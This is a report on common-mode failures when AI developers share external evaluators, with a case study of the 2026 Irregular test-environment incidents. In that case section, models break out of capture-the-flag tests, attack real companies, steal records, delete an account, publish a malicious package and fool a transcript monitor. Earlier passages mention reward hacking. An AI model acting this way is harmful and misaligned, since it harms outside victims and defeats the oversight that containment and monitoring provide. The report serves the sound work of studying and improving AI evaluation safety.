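# Common-mode failures when AI developers share the same external evaluators

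## What external evaluators do for AI developers

An external evaluator is a private or government organisation that tests AI models it did not build. The models come from frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI: Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Google, Meta and a few others. Before releasing a new model, these companies want to know whether it could help somebody make a biological weapon, break into a computer network or speed up AI research.

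Developers do most of this testing themselves. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with stricter and looser safeguards, the company ran the majority of its tests in-house. It also engaged outside testers, whose input fed into its risk judgements and its decision to launch. (A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and their results. This one runs to more than 200 pages.)

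### Why developers bring in outsiders

Developers use external evaluators partly for their expertise. Knowing how to train a language model does not qualify someone to judge its advice on growing a virus. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a panel of specialists who tested their own biological scenarios on a version of GPT-5 that refuses no requests. They then scored how much its guidance would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice.

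Outsiders also think of different tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company's partners offer more diverse scenarios than it could build alone. Developers who write their own tests tend to cover what they have already thought of. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, adds that a safety claim is more credible if it still holds when an outsider tests it with a different method.

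The developer is also selling the system it reports on, so a buyer or regulator has reason to discount its report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that publishing everything would not fix this, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. Outside evaluators therefore have to examine those details on the public's behalf, but their independence varies. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and no payment depends on the results. However, it also reviews and approves what they publish.

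The evaluators differ in who funds them and what they know. Irregular is a security firm with offices in Israel and the United States, and developers are its customers. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a typical job as at least thousands of simulations across several models, with a turnaround of 48 to 72 hours. METR is a non-profit research group that studies how much AI systems can do on their own, especially in AI research. In November 2026, it published an evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, carried out under an unpaid agreement with Anthropic (METR 2026). The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic on simulated computer networks in the summer of 2026.

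### Agreeing the scope and opening access

Before testing how well a new model can break into networks, for example, the developer and the evaluator settle what the test should establish. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes three claims: that a model can do something when testers push it as hard as they credibly can, that its safeguards withstand an attack, and that one model beats another under equal conditions. A good test of one claim may provide little evidence about the others. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR did not try to verify compliance with the thresholds in Anthropic's policies, and it did not assess the model's alignment (roughly, whether its aims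 are the ones its developers intended).

Scope also covers whether the model may access the internet, which safeguards are removed, who monitors the run, and when they should stop it. OpenAI (2026) promised in August to review how it settles these points with its testers, after two of them reported incidents.

This is the first place where a setup error can get in, because each side can do its own part as planned and still misunderstand what the other is doing. For example, the developer might write instructions for an offline test while the evaluator prepares a machine with a live connection. Neither would notice by checking only its own work, so someone has to compare the two parts. Irregular now plans a clearer process for documenting each test's setup and agreeing on it with customers.

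The developer then gives the evaluator access to the model. Usually the model stays on the developer's computers, and the evaluator's software sends it requests through an API. METR had API access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days, with the model's reasoning visible (METR, 2026). Anthropic also supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. The longest continuous access any outside tester had to GPT-5 was between two and three weeks, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes researchers who get days instead of weeks, and who often share a single connection with other testers and quickly hit its usage cap.

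Some evaluators are gaining more access to developers' internal work. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would become "embedded assessors", with access to some internal models and training processes. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objected that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

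The access evaluators get can lead to errors, because they may test a model that differs from the one the public gets. They work on a snapshot, a copy saved at one point in training, and the developer may continue training the model afterwards. METR's observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 date from September 23, nearly seven weeks before METR published them. Only the developer can say how much a model has changed in such an interval.

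### Switching off the safeguards

A released model is trained to refuse certain requests, and separate programs called classifiers monitor for misuse and block it. For many tests, the developer removes some or all of these protections. Outside testers of GPT-5 used it with the normal filters on, with the filters off, and in a "helpful-only" version without the training to refuse.

Testing a model without its safeguards measures what it could do for somebody who got past them. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* lists ways this could happen, including jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model out of its refusals) and theft of the model itself. Safeguards also distort the measurement, because a model scores zero whether it refuses a task or cannot do it. If the developer leaves a filter on by mistake, the model looks safer than it is. The evaluator can catch this by checking the transcripts for refusals,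 and the developer by checking its own settings.

When the safeguards are off, only the containment around the test keeps the model inside. Anthropic said that testing this way is safe only if the evaluation is "appropriately contained".

### Building the test environment

The test environment consists of the computers, network, tasks and instructions the model works with. Evaluators usually test hacking ability with a capture-the-flag exercise, a format that human security specialists also train on. The evaluator hides secret information (the flag) on a machine in a simulated network, and the model has to break in and retrieve it without being told how.

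In one of Irregular's scenarios, for example, the model acts as an assistant to a malicious employee at a medium-sized company who wants data from a database that is off limits. The model has to survey the company's systems, find and use private keys, extract the data and try to avoid detection. Irregular's engineers build the whole fictional company, choose its name, check that no real company or website has that name, and give the model the internal addresses where it should find its target.

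Simulated environments for testing a model's hacking ability normally have no internet connection. The model is told to attack and its safeguards are off, so with internet access it can break into a real company's server. The more realistic the simulation, the harder it is for the model to tell real servers from fake ones. A model that can browse may also find the answer online, which makes its score invalid.

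Human attackers use the internet, and Irregular maintains that some test scenarios aren't realistic enough to be worth running unless models can use it too. UK AISI used to enable internet access deliberately so that models could download tools. But Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that this is no longer the institute's standard practice, and Semafor reported that Irregular has since cut off internet access entirely for the models it tests.

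More can go wrong when building the test environment than at any other step. Somebody can leave a connection open, as happened at Irregular in 2026, when models from several developers reached real systems. The instructions can misdescribe the environment. Even a careful check can become outdated, because a company name that was unused when the engineers chose it may belong to a real website a year later, even if the test hasn't changed. The evaluator is best placed to notice these problems, since it built the environment and can try to reach the outside world from inside it. A developer could run the same check or require the evaluator to run it, but it would have to think of doing so.

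### Running, scoring and watching

The harness is the software that gives the model its task and tools, records what it does and scores the result. In a capture-the-flag test, the harness first sends the model the task. The model replies with a command, the harness runs it and sends back the output, and this repeats until the model finds the flag or the budget runs out.

The harness and token budget can decide an evaluation's result. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking exercises when the harness condensed earlier steps so that the model could still see the important ones. In a UK AISI test, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget. A poor harness or a small budget therefore makes a model look weaker than it is, without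 causing a crash that would reveal the mistake. The developer knows best how to get the most out of its own model, and OpenAI now gives evaluators guidance on this, but a developer has little incentive to dispute a reassuringly low score.

Scoring a capture-the-flag test is easy in principle, since the model either produced the flag or did not. Other tests need judgement. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model can complete at a given reliability. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from reward hacking, which means exploiting a shortcut in the task or the scoring. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Scores can also be too low, because a missing file or a wrong answer key can make a task impossible, and the failure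 is counted against the model.

The remedy in both cases is to read the transcripts, but the developer does not always have them. For some outside evaluations OpenAI arranged "zero-data retention", under which the developer keeps no record of the traffic, so only the evaluator can read the transcripts. Live monitoring is also difficult. Irregular points out that most existing security tools flag nearly everything a model does in a hacking test, because the model is supposed to be hacking. Live monitoring can still work. In July 2026 UK AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days into a test in which models had strayed outside the simulated network, and the institute contained the activity within about an hour. OpenAI, whose model was one of those involved, heard about it six days later.

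### From report to system card

The evaluator writes up its findings, and the developer usually sees the text first. For the Claude evaluations, METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final wording. Confidentiality can severely limit what is published. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could still share its highest-level conclusions about risk. An outside reader of such a report is unlikely to spot an error in the evaluation's setup.

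Finally, the developer cites the result. In the opening summary of the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it believes the risk from automated AI research remains low, and adds that METR's external testing "produced findings consistent with this assessment". A hurried reader will take that as a separate measurement. But METR called its assessment preliminary and based it primarily on information from Anthropic and background knowledge of earlier models, supplemented by a small number of its own tests.

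At most of these steps, two parties could in principle catch a mistake, but much of the testing setup belongs to the evaluator, which reuses it across clients. METR runs a shared set of tasks on models from different companies and lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming (covertly pursuing aims of their own), argues that an outside group can bring together rare expertise and share it across several developers. But the same arrangement can also spread a misconfigured network or a faulty scoring rule.

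## What a common-mode failure is

Nuclear plants and airliners rely on backups. If one cooling pump stops, a second takes over. If each pump has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing when needed, and the pumps fail independently, the chance of losing both is 1 in a million. But if a technician has filled both with the wrong grease, both may seize on the same day, and the chance of losing both is roughly the chance that the technician made the mistake. Engineers call this a common-cause or common-mode failure, and the terms apply fairly well to AI testing.

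### One cause, one way of failing

The terms "common cause failure" and "common mode failure" mean different things. Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online dictionary, defines *common cause failures* (2015) as failures of several items, otherwise considered independent, that result from a single cause. Its entry for *common mode failures* (2024) covers different items that fail in the same way, possibly from different causes. If a flood short-circuits one pump and jams the valve on another, the failures share a cause but not a mode. Two pumps that both overheat have failed in the same mode, even if one had a blocked filter and the other a worn bearing.

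Electropedia's nuclear definition of *common mode failure* (2014), which credits the International Atomic Energy Agency, requires items to fail both in the same manner and because of a single event or cause. This definition suits AI testing best, because the worry is that one mistake will make several safety tests go wrong in the same way.

People use the terms "common-mode failure" and "common-cause failure" inconsistently. *On the definition of common-cause failures*, a note in the journal *Nuclear Safety*, states that no standard definition exists and that the term "means different things to different people". An oil-industry standard in the IADC Lexicon's *Common-Cause Failure* entry explains that people confuse the two names because components that fail from a shared cause normally also fail in the same way.

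The NRC, which regulates nuclear power in the United States, applies four criteria when it looks for common-mode failures in failure reports. At least two components must have failed or deteriorated, or have a defect that would make them fail when needed. This must happen within a period short enough to put the plant's safety function in doubt. The failures must lie within the components' boundaries, and they must share a single cause and a "coupling mechanism".

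The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Collection and Analysis of Multi-Unit Common-Cause Failure Events* (2022) defines a coupling factor as whatever links the separate failures and exposes several components at once. Suppose an evaluator's engineer mistakenly leaves a test network connected to the internet, and the evaluator runs five developers' models on that network. The engineer's mistake is the cause, and the reuse of the network is the coupling factor. If the evaluator used a separate network for each developer, the same mistake would affect only one of them. A remedy can therefore make mistakes rarer or stop them from spreading, but a remedy that does one may not do the other.

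### Single points of failure, cascades, coincidences and monocultures

A single point of failure is a part with no backup, so the whole system stops when that part fails. It is a feature of the system's layout and exists even when nothing goes wrong. Common-mode failures can happen without a single point of failure. The nuclear agency's records include pumps at separate sites that were not physically connected. Their operators had all used an unsuitable grease after the manufacturer stopped making the old one.

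Aviation regulators treat a common-mode failure as a single failure. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance to aircraft makers, defines a "single failure" to include any set of failures that nobody can show to be independent. A manufacturer that wants credit for having two systems must show that one cause will not disable both.

In a cascade, one failure triggers the next. The international standard that the IADC Lexicon reproduces excludes cascades from common-cause failure, which it limits to failures that "are not consequences of each other". The NRC's *Item C-13* likewise lists domino effects separately from identical components failing under identical conditions. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) applies the distinction to large groups of AI agents built on one model, which may fail together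 because of what they share or because a compromised agent affects the others. The two kinds of failure need different defences, because a barrier between developers would stop a cascade but would not help if all of them had received the same faulty test.

Coincidence is the simplest alternative: two evaluators make unrelated mistakes in the same month.

A monoculture is a standing condition in which many members of a group have the same weakness. The word comes from farming, where a field of identical plants can stay healthy for years until a disease arrives that they are all susceptible to. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) applies it to software that the same kind of AI model writes, defends and tests. Nuclear analysts use the term "common cause component group", which the NRC applies to components with a high potential to fail together, usually because they have the same manufacturer,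 maintenance or environment. Five developers that all rely on one evaluator form such a group, but they have a common-mode failure only when something goes wrong.

### A counterfactual test

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency defines a root cause as the most basic reason for a failure "which, if corrected, could prevent recurrence". This definition suggests treating a cluster of incidents as a common-mode failure if correcting one thing would have prevented all of them. The incidents at the five developers meet this test if closing one connection at the evaluator would have protected all five. If each developer needed a different repair, the failures were separate and coincided by chance.

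The single cause of a common-mode failure must be a specific fault that somebody could have corrected without stopping the testing. Otherwise any group of faulty tests would count as a common-mode failure, because none of them would have gone wrong if nobody had tested AI models.

Cascades also pass the test, since preventing the first failure prevents the rest. But in a cascade, the problem reaches the other developers only through the first, so they would not have been affected if the first had avoided it. The shared faulty network caused a common-mode failure because each developer ran its own model on it, so the others would have been affected even if the first had not.

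The test can also have several correct answers. The nuclear agency notes that the root cause may vary with the defence one has in mind. After the 2026 incidents at Irregular, Anthropic listed several measures, on its own side and its partner's, that could have prevented them or made them less likely, including checking every internet path beforehand and watching the logs live. Passing the test therefore shows that a shared cause existed, but not who should have dealt with it. Corrections also differ in how many developers they would have protected. If Anthropic had checked its own runs more carefully but told no one what it found, it would have protected only itself.

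### Two forms in AI testing

A common-mode failure can occur across developers when one evaluator's error affects several of them. In the 2026 case, for example, Irregular traced its customers' disclosures to one underlying issue.

Several evaluators can also test one model and all miss the same fault because they share a weakness, such as a common set of test questions. The FAA defines redundancy as having more than one *independent* means of doing a job, so by that definition these evaluators were never fully redundant. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) makes the same point with a model from reliability engineering, in which extra reviewers never catch the faults that their shared components hide from all of them. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) raises the same concern about methods for making AI safe, and recommends that researchers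 favour methods that fail for different reasons from the leading ones.

The nuclear industry has a counterpart to each form. When two backup pumps in one reactor fail together, the reactor loses its redundancy. When the same kind of failure occurs at different sites, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency calls it a "fleet" event. Without searching specially for fleet events, the agency found 16 among 87 events that affected more than one reactor. Those with a known number of sites affected between two and five. All 16 came from shared design or organisation rather than a physical link.

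The agency also notes that analysts typically leave fleet events out of a site's risk model because the sites don't depend on one another directly. That is reasonable for estimating one site's risk, but the model then doesn't show how many other sites would fail with it. Likewise, an AI developer that assesses only its own testing can't see how many other developers' testing would fail at the same time.

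### Five developers and one evaluator

Suppose five developers each face a 10% chance per year of a serious setup error in their external testing. If each has its own evaluator, and the evaluators err independently, an average of 0.5 developers are affected per year (5 × 0.1). There is a 59% chance that none are affected (0.9⁵) and a 41% chance that at least one is. The chance that all five are affected is 1 in 100,000 (0.1⁵).

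Now suppose all five use one evaluator, which has the same 10% chance of an error, and any error reaches every client. The average number of developers affected is still 0.5, because there is a 10% chance of affecting all five. But the chance of at least one failure drops from 41% to 10%, and the chance of all five failing together rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. With two evaluators, one serving three developers and the other serving two, both probabilities fall between these values.

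| Developers hit in a year | Five separate evaluators | Two evaluators | One shared evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 81% | 90% |
| One | 33% | 0 | 0 |
| Two | 7.3% | 9% | 0 |
| Three | 0.8% | 9% | 0 |
| Four | 0.05% | 0 | 0 |
| Five | 0.001% | 1% | 10% |
| Average number hit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Sharing an evaluator therefore bunches the failures into fewer, larger events without raising the expected number of developers hit. In the column for separate evaluators, two or more developers are hit in about 8% of years, so coincidental failures can easily look like a pattern even when they have no shared cause.

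*A simulation of the insurance industry* found a related effect among simulated insurers that relied on one to four risk models. The number of models hardly affected the total number of bankruptcy events, but it greatly affected the number of very large ones.

Each developer's own risk is 10% in every column, so a developer that considers only its own risk has no reason to avoid a popular evaluator. Banks are in a similar position. *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* explains that a bank lowers its own chance of failure by spreading its investments, but if many banks spread them in the same way, several become more likely to fail together. Seeing the problem requires looking at all of the banks, or all of the developers.

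The calculation assumes that an error at the shared evaluator always reaches all five clients. In practice, developers may order different tests, or their models may respond differently to the same fault. If each error instead has an independent 50% chance of reaching each client, the evaluator must err in 20% of years to keep each developer's risk at 10%. The chance that at least one developer is hit becomes 19%, and the chance that all five are hit falls from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 160, which is still more than 600 times the figure for separate evaluators.

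### When bunching makes things worse

Bunching increases the expected harm if harm grows faster than the number of developers hit, but makes no difference if harm grows in proportion to that number. If harm grows with the square of the number, two failures count as 4 and five count as 25, so the expected yearly harm is 0.7 with five separate evaluators, 1.4 with two and 2.5 with one. Harm might grow like this if the same few specialists had to investigate every incident, because most incidents would have to wait if five happened at once.

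A shared evaluator could make up for this by making fewer errors, since it has more clients to pay for good engineers and more runs to learn from. On these figures, it would have to cut its yearly chance of an error from 10% to 2.8% to cause no more expected harm than five separate evaluators.

When errors bunch together, comparing developers' results also no longer exposes them. If one evaluator reports that a model cannot plan a network attack and another finds that a rival's similar model can, somebody is likely to ask why. If one evaluator makes the same mistake with every model, the results agree, and a reader may take the agreement as confirmation. This matters most for a false pass, which reports a dangerous ability as absent when it is present, because no visible failure reveals the mistake.

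Sharing an evaluator also increases the disruption after a mistake is discovered. If five developers use the same evaluator and it suspends its tests to repair them, all five must delay their launches, find a replacement at short notice or go ahead without the test. If each developer used a separate evaluator, the other four could continue.

A shared fault can be less harmful than independent ones if the first incident does most of the damage, for example because any escape from a test turns the public against such testing. In that case, the 10% chance of an incident from a shared fault is much better than the 41% chance from independent ones. A shared fault can also be quicker to fix, because one client's discovery can warn the rest and one repair protects them all, whereas five unrelated faults must each be found separately.

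The strength of the case against sharing evaluators therefore depends on what goes wrong. When models break into outside companies, the total harm to those companies is roughly the sum of the harm from each break-in, so the main argument against sharing is the disruption afterwards. The case is stronger when an evaluator wrongly passes a model, because comparing its results with another evaluator's might have been the only warning.

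### Three borderline cases

If an evaluator mistakenly leaves its test network connected to the internet, one developer's model might attack a real company while another's looks up the answer and earns a score it does not deserve. These failures share a cause, but the models fail in different ways, so strictly they are common-cause failures rather than a common-mode failure. They would count as common-mode if both were described more broadly as "a model reached the internet when it should not have". That description is adequate for planning the repair, since closing the connection fixes both, but not for adding up the harm, because a break-in and an inflated score harm different people.

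In another case, two evaluators with no clients in common each leave a connection open in the same week because an engineer at each mistyped a firewall rule. Correcting either rule would have protected only that evaluator's clients, so this is a coincidence. If both engineers had instead copied the rule from the same online tutorial, correcting the tutorial would have prevented both incidents. They would then be a common-mode failure, even though the evaluators never dealt with each other. The two situations look identical from outside, which is a good reason to follow the FAA and not assume independence until somebody has checked.

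Finally, suppose that one evaluator's scoring rule rejects some correct answers, giving one developer a misleadingly low score in March and a second developer a misleadingly low score in October. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency groups events at several reactors together if they happen within a year of each other, partly because a fault can stay hidden for a long time. For test results, the relevant period is how long people rely on them. If the first model is still on sale in October and its system card still reports the March score, both developers are relying on wrong results at once, and the case counts as a common-mode failure. If the first developer withdrew its model in June, the two errors never overlapped, and the case is closer to one fault causing two separate failures.

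## How one misconfigured test environment affected four developers in 2026

In 2026, AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' computers during hacking tests that Irregular had built. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises against made-up companies, and all their activity was meant to stay inside the simulation, but some of the test machines could reach the internet. Almost all the information about the case comes from the companies involved, and their statements don't agree on every point.

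### Two mistakes in the setup

The first mistake was an open internet connection. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, and OpenAI's models received the same false message. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter, who said that these tests typically did have internet access and that the two companies had never fully agreed on how to run them. Irregular maintains that the access was unintentional.

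The second mistake was giving the fictional company in one exercise a name that turned out to belong to a real but little-known website. Irregular's engineers had also given the model the correct internal addresses, and it kept to them in the vast majority of runs, but in a handful of runs a model targeted the real site instead.

The open internet connection is the shared cause by the counterfactual test. Without it, the borrowed name would have done no harm. The connection could lead to a break-in even without the name, and it did in three of the four incidents that Anthropic eventually found. The name explains why models from different developers ended up attacking the same website.

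The test environment had several routes to the internet. According to the longer analysis that Anthropic published in September, one model found login details inside the exercise that let it reach the internet, and two others got out through the machines they were supposed to be attacking. Only one of the four incidents involved a machine that was directly connected, so closing that connection would have prevented only that incident. To prevent all four, someone would have had to isolate the whole environment and try every route out before the tests began.

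This also helps explain why the two companies' accounts seem to conflict. Irregular traces the issue to "a single evaluation scenario", while Anthropic reports that its first three incidents each arose in a different scenario. Irregular's account focuses on the exercise with the borrowed name, which affected several of its customers. The two statements are compatible if "the issue" means the borrowed name, but not if it means the internet access.

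### What the Claude models did

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin reviewing its own hacking tests on July 23. It stopped all of them that day and identified three incidents the next. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs (each a single attempt at one exercise) in which Claude could have reached the internet. Six of those runs had led to break-ins at three organisations, the earliest in April.

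Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and the borrowed name. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model spent about 1,800 actions attacking the intended target without finding the flag. It then found the real company and attacked it instead, downloading users' records and deleting an account. Across the four runs, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.

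The model also found accounts on the site with names like "ctf@example.com". Anthropic suspects that other AI instances had left them. Those instances could equally have been other runs of Claude or another developer's model. If they were another developer's, the accounts would have been visible evidence of the shared fault months before anyone recognised it.

In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package for its fictional target to install. It used PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. The package stayed up for less than an hour, and 15 outside systems ran it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that routinely scan new packages. One of the systems leaked login details, which the model used to get into the firm's database.

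In the third incident, the test environment automatically shut down an unreleased research model's target machine after 24 hours. The model searched for the machine, scanned roughly 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's systems.

Anthropic later found a fourth incident that its July review had missed. The review had relied on an AI agent to search for relevant transcripts, and the agent overlooked a set of them. Staff discovered the gap in August while assembling transcripts for METR. The fourth incident dated from January, earlier than the previous first known incident in April, and brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of all kinds and found nothing else as severe.

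In the January run, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It recognised that it could no longer solve the task and tried to give up, but a fault in Anthropic's harness stopped the exit command from working. It tried seven more times, and between attempts it found a way onto the internet, broke into an outsider's machine and read one person's private information. Closing the internet connection would have prevented this incident and protected every client. A working exit command might also have prevented it, but would have protected only Anthropic.

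### How the models reacted when the targets looked real

Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company and carried on. Mythos 5 suspected early in its run that it was on the real internet, but decided it wasn't, partly because it reasoned that a system date in 2026 had to be fake. The research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

In July, Anthropic found it mildly encouraging that the newest of the three models had behaved best, but warned against reading much into three uncontrolled cases. When its researchers replayed the research model's run from the moment it had stopped, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays, so its good behaviour in the original run may have been luck.

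The replays also suggested that the false instructions alone did not explain the models' behaviour. When researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from its run one piece at a time, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. Opus 4.7, by contrast, already accepted that the company was real but assumed that it had permission. In the unmodified replays, it acted against the company 69% of the time. Extra evidence that the business was genuine barely changed that, but a notice on the site forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and a direct note from the operator cut it to zero.

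Anthropic revised its assessment accordingly. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September it described them as both, and named two faults in the models, biased reasoning and a willingness to risk harm to finish a task.

The open connection was still a shared cause, but the same fault can reach several developers and do different amounts of damage, depending on how their models behave once they are outside the test environment. The models' own judgement was the last barrier, although nobody had designed the tests to rely on it.

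### What happened at OpenAI, Meta and Google

Irregular told OpenAI on July 29 that an OpenAI model had broken into a real website with the same name as a fictional target. The model had also found and used login details for the site. Irregular found no effects beyond the site's own data.

Meta has said the least. It confirmed on August 5 that one of its models had broken into an outside company's systems during a test at Irregular. The news site ComplexDiscovery reported that an Irregular spokesperson attributed the break-in to the same test environment fault that Anthropic had disclosed the week before.

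Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May. It guessed passwords in one case and used login details from a public repository in the other two. Heather Adkins, Google's security chief for engineering, said that Gemini mistook the sites for part of the authorised test. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google also reported that the model stopped once it determined that the companies were real, that it caused no damage, and that Google did not regard the behaviour as misalignment. That may be right, but Anthropic first reached a similar assessment and changed it after weeks of replaying transcripts. Google has not described any comparable work.

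| Developer | Outside organisations entered | When the incidents happened | How the developer found out | When the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Four | January, then from April | Own reviews, in July and August | July 30, and September 9 for the fourth |
| OpenAI | One | Not stated | From Irregular, July 29 | August 4 |
| Meta | One | Not stated | From Irregular, late July | August 5 |
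| Google | Three | May | From Irregular, end of July | September 18 |

The second column adds up to nine, but the number of separate victims is probably lower. Irregular acknowledges that models from more than one customer attacked the same website, so the table may count it several times.

*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) places all the incidents in May. That is correct for Google's, but Anthropic's first two known cases occurred in January and April, according to its records. The environment therefore either leaked continuously for at least six months before anyone noticed, or leaked, stopped and leaked again. A continuous leak is more likely, since the research model got out by the same route that the Opus 4.6 version had used in January.

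### Why nobody noticed for months

Irregular says the break-ins occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. At a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, someone who read 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts in full would have had less than a 10% chance of finding a break-in (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%). A 95% chance would have required reading about 30,000 transcripts, which was not feasible when results were usually due in two or three days.

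The fault behind the break-ins was much easier to find than the break-ins themselves. On a directly connected machine, it was present in every run, and one attempt to load an outside web page would have exposed it. The indirect routes needed more work, because someone testing from the model's own machine might have found no connection. They would have had to try the login details in the exercise and check what the target machines could reach. Even so, the list of checks was finite, and none of them required seeing a model break in.

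Automatic monitoring might not have caught everything either. Anthropic later ran one of its monitors, an AI model that reads transcripts after the fact, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model kept writing that everything was simulated and the monitor treated this as true. When the researchers hid the model's reasoning from the monitor, the share flagged rose to about 50%. A false statement in the instructions could therefore mislead both the model and, through the model's reasoning, the monitor.

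Irregular failed to confirm that the environment was sealed. It checked the fictional company's name when it designed the exercise but missed the real website. It had no systematic process for repeating the check before each run, and no monitoring that could pick out an attack on a real company from thousands of permitted attacks on fictional ones.

Anthropic told its models that they were offline without checking that this was true. Its instructions also didn't list the systems the model was allowed to attack, and Anthropic thinks a clear list would probably have kept Claude off the internet. It didn't monitor the runs live, and its exit command was broken in at least one of them. The company admits that both it and Irregular could have read the transcripts and network logs more thoroughly.

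Five companies, counting Irregular, could have asked for a test of the connection. Despite this redundancy, OpenAI and Google learned of the problem only when Irregular told them. Neither of the two victim organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had detected the intrusion.

The discovery depended on the chance timing of OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in. Without that disclosure, Anthropic would have had no particular reason to search its old transcripts that week.

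### Why the public learned in stages

Sharing an evaluator helped the news spread quickly in private. Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected organisations on July 27. Irregular informed OpenAI two days later, and by the end of the month it had told all the developers it considered relevant.

The first and last announcements came 50 days apart because each developer decided for itself when to disclose the incidents. Google had known since the end of July but believed that public disclosure was not required, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). It confirmed the incidents on September 18, after *The Wall Street Journal* had learned of them.

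Irregular could have shortened the wait, since it was the only company that knew about all four cases. On August 7, a reporter asked it whether the problem had affected anyone besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Irregular replied that its investigation was ongoing and that it could not "go into further details" (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). By then it had notified Google. Irregular later explained that it had timed its report to follow its customers' statements out of respect for their processes, though an evaluator that depends on developers for its income also has an obvious reason to let them go first.

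Taking time before an announcement has some advantages. The victims should hear before the press does, and on July 30 Anthropic was still trying to reach one of the three. Because it moved quickly, Anthropic also had to correct the number of incidents, the earliest date and its account of what the models had believed. Irregular had fixed the fault before the first announcement, so the later delays did not leave anyone exposed to it.

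The delays hid the pattern. Constantin points out that four companies losing control of four models looks like a story about how capable AI has become, while a single badly configured test environment points to a problem with managing suppliers. For seven weeks, the public mostly had information that fit the first interpretation. A regulator counting failures in August would have had three announcements and no reliable way to tell how many faults lay behind them, or whether a fourth announcement was coming.

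### Two incidents that had other causes

Some reporting blamed Irregular for too much. Two of that summer's best-known incidents did not involve the firm's test environment, but ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* stated that all the incidents revealed so far had.

The first was the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's models escaped an isolated environment by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability. Irregular's environment already had an open connection, but closing it would not have prevented the break-in, so the break-in fails the counterfactual test. OpenAI has said explicitly that it is separate from the Irregular incident.

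The second case happened at UK AISI, in a hacking test that began on July 25. The institute had deliberately switched on internet access. Anthropic later reported that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs. Martin describes the model inventing online personas, planting malicious code in a real software project and sending deceptive emails to the project's developers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for two of the 19 events the institute identified. A repair at Irregular would not have prevented these events either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) likewise treats the two cases separately, one as a misconfiguration and the other as deliberate access.

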